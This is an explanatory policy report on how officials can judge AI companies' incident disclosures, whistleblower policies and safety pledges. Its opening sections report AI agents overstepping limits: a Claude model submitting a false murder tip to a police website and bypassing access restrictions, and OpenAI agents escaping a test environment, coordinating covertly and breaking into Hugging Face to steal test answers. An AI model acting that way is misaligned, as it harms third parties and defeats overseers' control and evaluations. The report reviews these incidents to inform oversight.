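On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, was doing an exercise that required it to come up with example tasks on randomly selected web pages and carry them out. One page was on PhillyUnsolvedMurders.com, where the Philadelphia police collect tips from the public. Claude filled in the form, indicating that it might have information about an unsolved murder, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). The tip was marked as spam and never reached the police, who later found it in the site's records.

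CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) reports that Anthropic told the department about the tip on October 7, which was 81 days after Claude sent it. Most of the delay seems to have occurred before Anthropic noticed the tip. Mitchell (2026), in *Anthropic AI Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip*, relays a TechCrunch report that the company discovered it more than two months after the event. If so, Anthropic notified the police less than three weeks after the discovery.

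Two days later Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which described four kinds of behavior. One was submitting a sensitive form on a real website, as Claude had done with the false tip. In other cases Claude had used a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, got around a restriction to reach data behind a fee or an access token, or used link-shortening services to evade limits on a tool that fetches web pages. Some of the websites belonged to federal, state and local government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases had "minimal real-world impact" and were much less severe than the earlier break-ins.

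Philadelphia's police were more concerned about it. *Police Furious After an Anthropic AI Model Submitted a Bogus Tip* (Landymore, 2026) reports that they complained, among other things, that months had passed before anyone told them. In a statement, they said unsolved cases involve "real victims, grieving families" and called on technology companies to stop their systems from sending false information to law enforcement. The harm was small largely because the tip ended up as spam. A more convincing one might have wasted a detective's time or upset a family.

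Anthropic began modifying its training to make such behavior less likely and suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. It also notified each agency involved and briefed the White House. IANS's *Anthropic says Claude AI took unintended actions on US government websites* (2026) reports that the series of unintended actions prompted a White House directive for AI companies to secure their systems.

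The case is evidence of both candor and weak monitoring at Anthropic. The police did not know that an AI model had written the tip, and none of the three sets of reporting rules would clearly have required the company to tell anyone. A company that cared only about its reputation could have said nothing. But the model had been acting on real websites for an exercise, and for more than two months nobody at the company noticed what it had done on this one.

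### A break-in that the victim announced

The public first heard about OpenAI's most serious incident of 2026 from the victim, Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. On July 16, Hugging Face announced that an AI agent had broken into some of its systems, but it didn't yet know which model was responsible. On July 21, OpenAI said the agent was its own (Willison, 2026, *OpenAI’s accidental cyberattack against Hugging Face is science fiction that happened*). OpenAI had been running a hacking test with some safeguards off, and the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face to steal the test's answers.

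Alspach (2026), in *5 Things To Know On OpenAI Hugging Face Autonomous Hack*, reported that Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, saw "no malicious intent" by OpenAI. Combs (2026), in *Did OpenAI underplay or overstate 'unprecedented cyber incident'?*, reported calls from others for "more transparency" two days after the company's statement.

OpenAI later published a long technical report that revealed earlier warning signs. In May, the company's agents had used an internal software storage system in unexpected ways to communicate with one another. In early July, they compromised that system and caused an outage. The Hugging Face break-in came afterwards, through a different flaw in the same system. According to OpenAI, the company detected the unexpected behavior itself, investigated it, and identified other organizations whose exposed credentials the agents had used. Outsiders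 can't tell whether OpenAI would have gone public if Hugging Face had kept quiet. Still, a company that publishes the warnings it missed gives critics information they could not have found on their own.

OpenAI's incident prompted Anthropic to begin the search that uncovered its own first three break-ins (Fortune, 2026). Without Hugging Face's announcement, both companies' incidents might have stayed unknown for longer. Another outsider, the UK AI Security Institute, published its own account of unsanctioned behavior by Claude Mythos 5 during a cybersecurity test, a case that Anthropic's September assessment left for later.

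Incident disclosures don't establish that Anthropic and OpenAI are the most accident-prone developers, because other companies may have had fewer incidents, searched less, or disclosed less. In its November 2025 review, the Future of Life Institute found no public evidence that xAI systematically shared incident data with the industry, and no reports on threats involving Meta's frontier models. An official can ask any of these companies whether it searched its test records after July 2026, how many it examined, and what it found.

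### Incident databases

Two public collections record AI incidents across the industry. The nonprofit Responsible AI Collaborative runs the AI Incident Database, which accepts submissions from anyone and includes near misses as well as actual harm. Its editors group the reports, many of them news articles, under the event they describe. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, has a monitor that uses software to find and classify incidents in news coverage. The monitor also records "hazards", events that could have led to harm but didn't.

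Both databases depend heavily on the press. No journalist could have written about the Philadelphia tip for 81 days, so a database built from news stories could not have included it. When the story came out, its mention of a murder made it more attractive to reporters than Claude's use of link shorteners. A famous company's small mistake may get more coverage than an obscure company's large one, and incidents inside a laboratory usually appear only after someone discloses them. A rise in the number of recorded incidents may reflect more accidents, more AI use or more journalists covering AI.

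The databases are therefore poorly suited to ranking companies but useful for looking up a single company before a meeting. An official who finds an incident that the company has never mentioned can ask why. Under the EU Code, signatories are also supposed to check incident databases, police and media reports, and social media for signs of serious incidents.

### What to ask about an incident

Policymakers can first check who found the incident. It is best if the company's own monitoring caught it within hours, and worse if the victim reported it. Anthropic's fourth break-in falls somewhere between, because the company found it only while preparing records for an outsider to review. This also supports outside review, because preparing for it can uncover incidents before the reviewers read anything.

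To judge how quickly a company responded, policymakers need to know when the incident happened, when the company discovered it, and when it told the people affected. A long delay before discovery suggests poor monitoring, while a long delay between discovery and notification suggests reluctance to disclose. Anthropic took about three months to notice its earliest April break-in but disclosed it within a week of starting its search, so its monitoring deserved more criticism than its willingness to disclose.

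An official should also find out whom the company told about an incident, and in what order. People who might be harmed need to know before the press does, and a regulator may need details that would be dangerous to publish. In October, Anthropic did not name the affected organizations because they asked it not to and because naming them could have exposed flaws in their systems. Those are fair reasons to keep the names from the public, but not from a government whose own websites were involved.

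The fix is the hardest part of a disclosure to judge. Nobody outside Anthropic can easily tell whether its new training works, but an auditor could check whether its internal evaluations still have live internet access. An official could ask when the company plans to restore that access, and under what conditions. OpenAI promised tighter network controls, regular automated security tests and a more centralized process for responding to incidents. It also reported that the guardrails it uses in its products would have flagged the Hugging Face break-in as unsafe, so an official could ask whether those guardrails now run during its internal tests.

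If a company's account of an incident is vague, policymakers can ask for the details listed in the EU Code: the start and end dates, the harm and who suffered it, the chain of events, the model involved, the root cause, and the company's response. Any government can request these details by letter, even where the Code does not apply.

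## What do whistleblower protections tell an official?

Employees of an AI company know things that outsiders don't, such as whether managers left a worrying test result out of a system card or approved a release over a colleague's objection. When OpenAI's agents caused an outage inside the company in July 2026, staff had a chance to recognize the danger before Hugging Face announced its break-in.

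Whistleblower protections are meant to let employees report safety problems without losing their jobs or money. They also give an official more reason to trust a company's statements, because a false statement is riskier when hundreds of employees could safely contradict it. A careless company should have more to lose from these protections than a careful one, since its staff have more to report.

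### What an outsider can check

The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit that supports whistleblowers in the AI industry, grades companies on how open they are about their reporting systems. Its campaign page, *AI Companies*, places a company at Level 0 if it says only that it has a policy and gives a contact address. A Level 1 company publishes the policy. A Level 2 company also publishes results, such as how many reports staff made, what came of them, and how many of the staff who made them later left. The levels measure only openness, so a company can reach Level 1 with a bad policy.

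When AIWI launched its campaign in July 2025, OpenAI was the only frontier company that had published its whistleblowing policy, according to WIN (2025), a network of whistleblowing organizations. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that one AI company, which AIWI declined to name, responded to the campaign with a cease-and-desist letter. Anthropic has since published its policy. But in July 2026 the Future of Life Institute gave all nine companies in its index zero for measuring how well their whistleblowing systems work. By comparison, 54% of the 70 Dutch companies in a 2024 study cited by AIWI published whistleblowing statistics.

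The institute scored each company's policy from 0 to 10 on 29 points, based on international standards and some concerns specific to AI. It gave zero wherever it found no information. The table shows the average and three of the more revealing parts.

| Company | Full policy public? | Average score | Separate channel for complaints about executives | Safety exception to confidentiality and non-disparagement agreements | Investigation process |
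|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Yes, for breaches of its safety framework | 5.7 | 0 | 9 | 3 |
| Google DeepMind | No | 5.6 | 10 | 9 | 5 |
| OpenAI | Yes | 5.4 | 10 | 7 | 6 |
| Meta | No | 4.7 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| xAI | No | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Alibaba Cloud | No | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mistral | No | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | No | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Z.ai | No | 0.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The top three averages are too close to rank the companies. Google DeepMind's score is also based on its own survey answers, which outsiders can't compare with the policy. Anthropic has a second, broader policy that it keeps internal, so its zero for complaints about executives may only mean that the public document doesn't describe such a channel. An official could ask both companies for the full text of their policies.

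The survey's 16 questions on whistleblowing are more useful than the averages when preparing for a meeting. OpenAI answered that its investigators can look into senior managers and hire outside experts without approval. It promised to acknowledge a report within seven days and give an update within 30. But OpenAI selected contractors and suppliers, but not former employees, as people the policy protects from retaliation. It also didn't select misleading statements to regulators or the public as a concern the policy covers.

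OpenAI said it fully protects disclosures to outsiders, but its explanatory note mentions only government agencies "charged with the enforcement of any laws or regulations". A member of parliament or an adviser in a foreign ministry might not qualify, so officials should ask whether an employee could speak to *them* under the policy.

Meta told the institute that it was developing a way for staff to report violations of its safety framework, anonymously if they wished. All reports would go to an internal governance body, the Chief AI Officer, and the Director of Alignment and Risk. This might work well for a complaint about a junior manager, but an employee who thinks the Chief AI Officer approved a dangerous release would need another route, such as the board.

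### OpenAI's agreements with departing staff

In 2024, researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI and refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement, a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he risked losing nearly $2 million in equity he had already earned. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter, "A Right to Warn". They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal acts, while many of the risks they feared were still legal.

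In July 2024, insiders complained that OpenAI's agreements seemed to require staff to get permission before going to regulators. The company denied ever trying to prevent such reports and published its whistleblowing policy in October. Until the agreements became public, an official might have been reassured by the lack of criticism from former employees, without knowing how much money some of them could lose by speaking out.

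OpenAI has since dropped the rule that tied equity to silence, and it updated its policy in January 2026. It told the Future of Life Institute that its confidentiality clauses can limit what people say in public but not what they report internally or to regulators. In specific cases, the company still uses non-disparagement agreements in which both sides promise not to criticize each other. An official could ask how many former safety staff have signed one.

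These changes haven't ended disputes about retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI fired an executive, Ryan Beiermeister, after she opposed a planned erotica feature in ChatGPT. The company said she had discriminated against a male employee, which she denies, and that her objections had nothing to do with her firing. Sayidali and colleagues argue that such a dispute discourages other employees because almost nobody can prove retaliation. Outsiders also can't rule out the company's explanation.

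The Information's *OpenAI One-Ups Anthropic with New Whistleblower Policy* reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies also lobbied against laws containing whistleblower protections, arguing that whistleblowers could expose trade secrets. The concern is real, but a report to a regulator needn't become public. Anthropic later endorsed California's SB 53, which contains such protections.

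### Meta's policy and its practice

Meta's average of 4.7 for policy quality isn't far below the leaders', but reviewers for the Future of Life Institute gave it only a D+ for governance. They considered its whistleblowing policy reasonable but undermined by "actively enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and other cases of suppressing dissent".

The agreement concerns Sarah Wynn-Williams, a former director of global public policy at Facebook who wrote a critical memoir, *Careless People*. Meta obtained an emergency arbitration ruling that bars her from promoting the book or disparaging the company, and she faces a $50,000 penalty for each breach. Meta says she signed the agreement voluntarily and must abide by it (Future of Life Institute, 2025).

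Meta may be right about the contract. The memoir was also about Facebook, so the case is weak evidence of how Meta would treat a researcher who reported a dangerous model. But that researcher would know about the penalties, and the institute found no statement from Meta that its agreements can't prevent safety disclosures. Meta could publish such a statement without giving up its case against Wynn-Williams.

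The reviewers also found that the records of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Alibaba did not match their policies. The allegations vary in strength. For example, a Google sales employee in London claimed she had lost her job for reporting a manager's misconduct, but a tribunal judge dismissed all three of her claims. An official who counts accusations without checking their outcomes could treat a company unfairly.

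### What the law protects

LawAI, a legal research group, points out that California law already protected employees who report violations of any law to a government agency or within their company. SB 53 added protection for employees who tell the authorities about a "specific and substantial danger" that may not be illegal. However, the danger must result from a catastrophic risk, for which the law sets the same high threshold as in its incident-reporting rules. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. Illinois's SB 315, which is not yet in force, contains similar clauses.

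SB 53's new protection covers only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. An engineer on another team who discovers a problem by chance might not qualify. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticizes late amendments that narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. So when a company says its staff have whistleblower protection under SB 53, an official should ask what share of them the law covers.

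Sayidali and colleagues use the Hugging Face break-in to show the remaining gap in whistleblower protections. It is unclear whether the law would have protected an OpenAI employee who warned a government body beforehand that a model might escape its test environment, since the warning might not have described a crime or a catastrophe on the scale California law requires.

A 2019 EU directive protects people who report breaches of EU law, and AIWI notes that this includes violations of the AI Act. In November 2025 the EU launched a secure tool for reporting concerns about AI companies, which lets employees reach regulators without relying on their employer. The EU's Code of Practice also suggests that companies remind workers of their whistleblower policy every year and publish it online. But because the directive protects reports of breaches, protection for an employee who reports a dangerous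 test could depend on whether the AI Act covers testing, which is disputed.

The United States has no federal law written for AI whistleblowers. The *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), a bipartisan bill, went to a Senate committee in May 2025 and was still waiting for a vote in August 2026. Its supporters had also proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defense bill in June. Anyone citing these protections would need to check first whether they have become law.

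The bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who reasonably believe they are reporting a substantial danger to public safety, public health or national security. They could report to a supervisor, a regulator or any member of Congress. An employee who suffered retaliation would only have to show that the report was a "contributing factor" in the retaliation, and could get the job back with double back pay. Companies couldn't use an agreement signed in advance to force the dispute into private arbitration.

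AIWI supports the bill but wants changes. According to its analysis, *The AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (Gitau, Sayidali and colleagues, 2026), the bill requires the employee to show that the company failed to "appropriately respond" to the danger. A company could then cite almost any response as a defense. The bill also doesn't explicitly cover lost equity, which can be worth far more than salary, or threats to an employee's visa.

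The bill also might not protect a researcher at an independent evaluation group from an AI company, because the researcher works for the group and not for the company. Gitau and colleagues give the example of an evaluator who sees that a company has published only its favorable results. They want the bill to cover anyone who has access to an unreleased system under a written agreement.

### How to read silence and departures

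If no employee has complained in public, the company may have no serious problem, or its staff may be afraid to speak. Suppose, with invented figures, that 100 companies have a serious hidden problem and 100 don't. Where staff can speak freely, someone speaks out at 60 of the companies with a problem and, through error or resentment, at 5 of the others. Of the 135 companies where nobody speaks out, 95 have no serious problem. An official who hears no complaints about one of these companies should therefore raise their estimate of the chance that it has no serious problem from 50% to about 70%.

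Now suppose that staff are afraid, and someone speaks out at only 5 of the companies with a problem and 1 of the others. Silence then raises the official's belief that a company has no problem from 50% to just 51%. If a company restricts its staff, their silence is very weak evidence in its favor, even if it has nothing to hide.

Employees can be afraid to report concerns even when their company has a good whistleblowing policy. In an anonymous survey by AIWI, one employee expected that using official channels would bring "subtle, indirect consequences rather than overt retaliation like termination". Another didn't know the company's procedures well and felt uncomfortable asking about them. A former employee said that managers automatically learned who had attended whistleblowing training. AIWI campaigns on this subject, and its respondents may not be typical. Companies could respond by publishing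 their own anonymous surveys of whether staff know and trust the reporting system.

A low number of internal reports isn't necessarily a good sign. AIWI cites a 2020 study of nearly two million internal reports at more than 1,000 US companies, which found that companies with more reports had fewer and smaller government fines and lawsuits. Well-run companies may both encourage more reports and break fewer rules, so the study doesn't prove that reporting prevented the fines. Still, a company that tells a minister it received no safety complaints last year should explain how it knows that staff were willing to make them.

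In a collection of cases from AI and other technology companies, AIWI found that whistleblowers usually went outside the company only after internal channels had failed. But a concern that a company quietly fixed is unlikely to appear in such a collection, so the cases can't show how often internal channels work.

People who leave have their own motives. They may have joined a competitor, want to sell a book, or resent a manager. They may also still own shares in the company, which gives them a financial reason to stay quiet. Kokotajlo's willingness to risk nearly $2 million makes it easier to believe he was sincere, though he could still have been wrong about the danger. When several people leave a safety team, it is reasonable to ask why, but people also change jobs for money or because a project has ended.

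An official can do more with a former employee's specific claim than with a general statement that they lost trust in the company. If the former employee says the company skipped a particular test before a release, the official can ask the company for the record of that test. If a confidentiality agreement prevents the former employee from speaking, the official can ask the company to waive it in writing for a private conversation with the government.

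## Which promises have companies kept, missed or rewritten?

A public promise is easier for outsiders to check than a former employee's accusation that a company broke its word, because anyone can compare the promise's wording with what the company did afterwards. AI companies have been making such promises to governments since 2023, so they now have the kind of track record that Goldman thought might be a novice's best evidence.

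An official can give each promise one of four verdicts. The company *kept* the promise if public evidence shows that it did what it promised by the due date. It *missed* the promise if it hadn't done so by then, even if it delivered later. It *rewrote the promise before it fell due* if it weakened, replaced or withdrew the promise before it had to act. The promise is *impossible to verify* if the wording is too vague to test or the evidence is inside the company.

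Some promises have no date and must be kept only when a certain event happens, such as a model reaching a dangerous threshold. For any promise, an official needs the exact wording from the day the company made it, since speeches and news reports can make it sound firmer than it was.

### The White House commitments of 2023

In July 2023 the Biden White House announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined that September, and Apple joined in July 2024. They all made the same eight commitments, including testing models for dangerous abilities, protecting model weights from theft and reporting publicly on each model's abilities and limits.

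In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored all 16 companies on the eight commitments. They divided the commitments into 30 indicators, each copied from the White House text, and gave every company a 1 or a 0 on each. Two of the researchers scored every company independently and agreed on 363 of the 480 scores, about 76%. The whole team settled the rest. They counted only what the companies had published about themselves by the end of 2024, not leaks or news stories.

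The companies' average score was 53%. OpenAI came first with 83%, meeting 25 of the 30 indicators, followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple came last with 13%, although it had signed only about five months before the researchers stopped collecting evidence. The seven original signatories averaged 69%, compared with 45% for the eight that joined in September 2023.

The companies did worst on protecting model weights. Eleven of the 16, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero. The paper gives the average for this commitment as 17% in its abstract and 22.9% in its results. The second figure can't be right, because only five companies scored above zero and none satisfied more than two of the three indicators, so the average can't exceed 21%.

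A score of 1 in this study roughly means that a company kept its promise, though sometimes the evidence is thin. Companies averaged 92% on labeling AI-generated audio and images, partly because those that don't generate either received full credit automatically. Wang and colleagues gave Meta the point for protecting children because of its work with two child-safety organizations, though they note that encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

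The fairest verdict for most of the zeros is "impossible to verify" rather than "missed". Only one of the eight commitments required companies to publish anything, so a company could have kept the other seven in private and still scored zero on them. Companies also have a good reason to keep some security measures secret.

Wang and colleagues blame the design of the commitments for much of this uncertainty. The White House and the companies set up no way to monitor what the companies did or to tell the public about it. Some commitments, such as a general one to "advancing privacy", were also too vague to test. The researchers recommend that future commitments state a specific goal and the evidence that would show a company had met it. They also recommend commitments that fit each company's business, and public progress reports, for example six months after signing.

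Before citing the 2023 commitments, an official should ask whether the company still considers itself bound by them. The signatories intended to follow them until regulations covering the same issues took effect. A company might now argue that California's SB 53 has replaced some of them.

### OpenAI's 20% pledge

About two weeks before the White House announcement, OpenAI made a promise that included a number. It was setting up a "superalignment" team to work out how people could control AI systems much smarter than themselves, and it would dedicate to this work "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years. ("Compute" means computing power, which is the main thing AI researchers need besides time.)

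The team lasted less than a year. Its two leaders, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved it. Leike wrote publicly that the team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Fortune, citing unnamed people familiar with the team, reported that it never received anything close to 20% and that OpenAI had repeatedly turned down its requests.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed with Leike that the company had "a lot more to do". In August 2024, after US senators asked about the pledge, Altman said OpenAI was committed to giving at least 20% of its computing resources to safety efforts across the company. OpenAI told the senators that it had always meant the pledge to cover the whole company rather than one team.

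OpenAI's 2023 pledge was for a fixed amount of computing power, a fifth of what the company had secured by that July. If it had ten times as much computing power in 2027, the pledged amount would be only 2% of the total. The 2024 version has no such cutoff, so it could amount to far more. But it covers "safety efforts", a much broader category than research on controlling superhuman AI, which might include filters that stop ChatGPT from giving offensive answers.

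OpenAI rewrote its original four-year pledge, which wasn't due until July 2027. Outsiders can't verify the new version unless OpenAI publishes how much computing power it has, how much goes to safety, and what it counts as safety. Any government could ask for this information.

### The Seoul commitments of 2024

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. The signatories promised to publish safety frameworks by the next summit, held in Paris on February 10 and 11, 2025. This promise is much easier to check than most of the 2023 ones, because a policymaker only has to see whether each company's framework was on its website by the deadline.

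| Record | Signatories |
|---|---|
| Published a framework by March 2025 | Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI |
| Published a draft in time and a finished version late | xAI |
| Not among the twelve companies on METR's December 2025 list | 01.AI, IBM, Inflection, MiniMax, Mistral, Samsung, Technology Innovation Institute, Z.ai |

Most of the companies in the first row kept the promise, some with only days to spare. Meta published its framework a week before the summit, and Amazon published its own on the opening day.

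xAI also published something on the opening day, but it was a draft that applied only to future models. The company said it would release an updated version within three months, which meant by about May 10. The update came out on August 20, more than three months late. xAI therefore missed a deadline it had set for itself, although it did eventually produce a framework.

The other eight companies missed the Seoul deadline and still weren't on METR's list ten months later. That list is now a year old, so an official should check a company's website before accusing it of having no framework. Some of the eight may have had less reason to write one. Inflection, for example, had lost its chief executive and most of its staff to Microsoft two months before it signed. Mistral and Z.ai don't have that excuse, because they still compete to build advanced models. Mistral has since signed the EU's Code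 of Practice, so it has to give the AI Office a framework whether or not the public can read it.

The deadline seems to have had some effect. Stelling and colleagues link the twelve frameworks to the Seoul summit, and several companies published theirs in the final week before the deadline. It probably helped that the date was fixed and that absences would be obvious at a public event. However, some companies, including Anthropic and OpenAI, had frameworks before the summit.

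### Two late safety reports

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on March 25, 2025, without a model card. It published a short one 22 days later, on April 16, and added more detail afterwards. Google said that the March release was "experimental" and that it would publish the full report when the model was generally available, but anyone with a free account could use the model within days of the March release.

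That August, 60 UK parliamentarians signed an open letter accusing Google DeepMind of breaking its Seoul commitments. The campaign group PauseAI organized the letter, and Time magazine reported it. Google DeepMind replied that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including the Seoul ones, and that its models go through rigorous safety checks, some done by outside testers.

The parliamentarians' complaint was reasonable, but they may have cited the wrong promise. The Seoul text commits companies to be open about how they assess risks but doesn't say how soon after a release. In the 2023 White House commitments, Google made a more specific promise to publish a report for every significant new public release. Those commitments don't set a deadline either, but a safety report should help people decide whether to use a model, so it should be available by the time they can start using it.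 By that standard Google was 22 days late, although it kept the promise under its own interpretation, which doesn't count experimental releases.

xAI released Grok 4 on July 9, 2025, also without a system card. Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic criticized the company publicly. Dan Hendrycks, a safety adviser to xAI, replied that it had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but xAI didn't publish the results at the time. Its model card came out on August 20, 42 days after the release.

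xAI took almost twice as long as Google but had promised less. It never signed the 2023 commitments, so only the Seoul text applied, with its undated promise of openness. In July 2025 outsiders had no way to confirm that the tests had taken place, and the right verdict then was "impossible to verify". By late August xAI had published results, so that verdict was out of date. An official who repeats either complaint today should give the dates and add that both companies did eventually publish a card.

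### The pledges to pause

The most important promises are about stopping. At Seoul the companies promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't keep its risks below their thresholds. Several also included a version of this pledge in their own frameworks. In July 2026, Axios reported that reviewers for the Future of Life Institute had criticized Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta for "moving the goalposts" after finding that all four had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause development near a danger threshold.

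| Company | Earlier pledge | Later version | The company's position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: pause training of more powerful models if safety measures fall behind | February 2026: delay development if it judges that it leads the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant | Pausing alone would not help if less careful developers continued |
| OpenAI | December 2023: continue developing a model only if its risk, after safeguards, is "high" or lower | April 2025: may adjust its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards | It would announce any change and remain more protective than the competitor |
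| Google DeepMind | May 2024: may put deployment or development on hold if safeguards are inadequate | February 2025: its use of safeguards may depend on whether other developers adopt similar ones | Safeguards protect society only if all the relevant developers have them |
| Meta | February 2025: "we will stop development" if it cannot reduce a critical risk | April 2026: a new framework, which the reviewers judged weaker on pausing | The new framework is "more rigorous" |

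Anthropic's change attracted the most attention because its original pledge had been central to its reputation. Version 3 of its Responsible Scaling Policy separates what the company will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic no longer promises to pause alone whenever safeguards fall behind. Jared Kaplan, a co-founder, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense when competitors were "blazing ahead".

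Google DeepMind's commitment was the weakest to begin with. In its 2024 framework, the company said only that it might pause, so it could have continued without breaking its promise. It later added another condition based on its competitors' behavior.

OpenAI's two versions are harder to compare because the 2023 rule was based on the risk that remained after safeguards, whereas the current "Critical" rating describes what a model can do. OpenAI launched GPT-6.2 Astra with a Critical rating in November 2026, but that doesn't show that the 2023 rule would have forbidden the launch. An official could ask OpenAI what rating the model would have received under that rule.

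The companies make a serious argument that if the most careful developer stops, the others will carry on, and the most advanced models will come from companies that worry less about safety. The developer that stopped would also lose the money and access to powerful models it needs for safety research. If a company has concluded that it would not pause, admitting this is more honest than leaving the promise on its website.

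Critics can reply that Anthropic and OpenAI already had strong competitors when they made their pledges in 2023, and that a pause pledge is useful only if a company will honor it when doing so hurts its business. If companies tie their restraint to competitors' behavior, the whole industry may also loosen its standards together, a risk Stelling and colleagues described. Chris Painter of METR, who read a draft of Anthropic's policy, told Time he thought the change showed that methods for assessing and reducing risk were not keeping up with what models can do. If he is right, the companies loosened their pledges as the pledges were becoming more likely to apply.

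Both sides could be right. Pausing alone may do little good, and a promise that a company can withdraw at any time gives a government little protection. Such a promise isn't really a costly signal, because the company can release itself from it. Either way, a voluntary pledge to pause can't replace a rule that applies to every developer.

No outsider has shown that any of the four companies continued past the point where its old pledge would have required a pause. All four pledges therefore count as rewritten before they required a pause, although Google DeepMind had promised little originally.

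On May 14, 2025, Anthropic narrowed one of its security standards so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders, such as employees with special access who might steal a model. Eight days later it released Claude Opus 4, the first model to which it applied that standard. Anthropic recorded the change in its policy's public history and may have had good technical reasons for it, since insiders are very hard to stop. But when a company relaxes a requirement shortly before having to meet it, officials should ask whether the company could have met the original.

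A rewritten promise may also contain new commitments that are easier to check. Anthropic's version 3 commits the company to publishing a risk report every three to six months. It published one in August 2026, so the next is due by the end of February 2027. Policymakers can check whether it comes out on time without understanding the report itself.

All four companies also signed the Seoul commitments, which include a promise not to develop or deploy a dangerous model, with no exception for what competitors do. An official could read that promise aloud in a meeting and ask whether the company still stands by it.

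### The White House Accord of 2026

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. The companies were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI, which now belongs to SpaceX. Amazon and Microsoft, which had both signed in 2023, did not sign. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*), but it creates no new legal requirements.

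*Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the four layers of control the accord calls for. A company should have internal controls that monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, including whether they break into other systems. An internal team should check that the controls work and that staff fix any problems. An independent external auditor or evaluator should also assess the controls. An independent board committee should receive reports from the other three layers and oversee the fixes.

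This is a sensible structure, and banks have used something like it for years. But the September text had no dates, so no company could have missed a deadline. That changed on December 3, when the administration's AI task force met the six companies. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026) lists the five commitments that the White House published afterwards.

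| Due date | What each company committed to | What an official can look for |
|---|---|---|
| December 31, 2026 | Form an internal team to monitor model safety | The name of the person who leads it and whom that person reports to |
| December 31, 2026 | Hire an external auditor | The auditor's name and the date of the contract |
| December 31, 2026 | Announce a roadmap and timeline for technical safety controls | A public document with dates in it |
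| January 31, 2027 | Have minimum internal standards for those controls | The standards themselves, or a summary |
| January 31, 2027 | Try to have independent board members meet and check that the company is following the accord | The date of the meeting and the names of the members |

On January 1 anyone will be able to check whether each company has named an auditor. If a company says it has "engaged a leading firm" but won't name it, the verdict should be "impossible to verify", not "kept". The same applies to the internal team, since a company could retitle people who already do this work.

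The last commitment is the weakest. According to the White House statement quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, each company "will aim to have" the committee meet by January 31. A company that misses the date can say that it tried, though an official can still record that no meeting took place.

The accord also leaves open what the auditor is supposed to do. In September the auditor's job was to assess whether the company's controls work, but in the December statement it was to "monitor model safety", which sounds more like testing models than auditing a company. A firm that is good at one may have little experience of the other. An official should ask each company for the part of the contract that describes the auditor's work.

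Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could hire an auditor on December 31, receive no report in 2027 and still have kept its promise. TechSpot's *Trump unveils voluntary AI safety pact, backs more data centers* (2026) adds that companies apparently can choose their own evaluators and don't have to publish the findings, and that the agreement mentions no consequences for failing to comply.

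The accord doesn't settle who is qualified to be an auditor either. Avani Desai, the chief executive of Schellman, a firm that sells AI assessments, calls this kind of gap a "giant loophole" and asks who audits the auditors (Desai, 2026, *Schellman CEO*). Her firm would probably benefit from a rule requiring accredited assessors, but her question still matters because a company with a free choice of auditor can pick an undemanding one.

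The minimum standards due in January are internal, so each company will write its own. Faisal (2026), in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*, objects that the "critical areas" the controls must cover have no definition. The September text gives some guidance by mentioning cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, but it doesn't set a level of risk that a company must stay below. Tom Wheeler, a former chairman of the US Federal Communications Commission, criticizes the accord more broadly for leaving companies free to decide the scope and scale of their own oversight (Wheeler, 2026, *Trump’s ‘morally binding’ AI pact is not enough*).

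The accord improves on the 2023 commitments by including dates and a government task force that has already met the companies once to discuss them. But it repeats an old mistake by omitting any equivalent of the public progress report that Wang and colleagues recommended, so outsiders will again depend on what each company chooses to announce. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, signed the accord but told reporters it was only "a start", Basu reports. The accord's text mentions that laws or regulations might follow.

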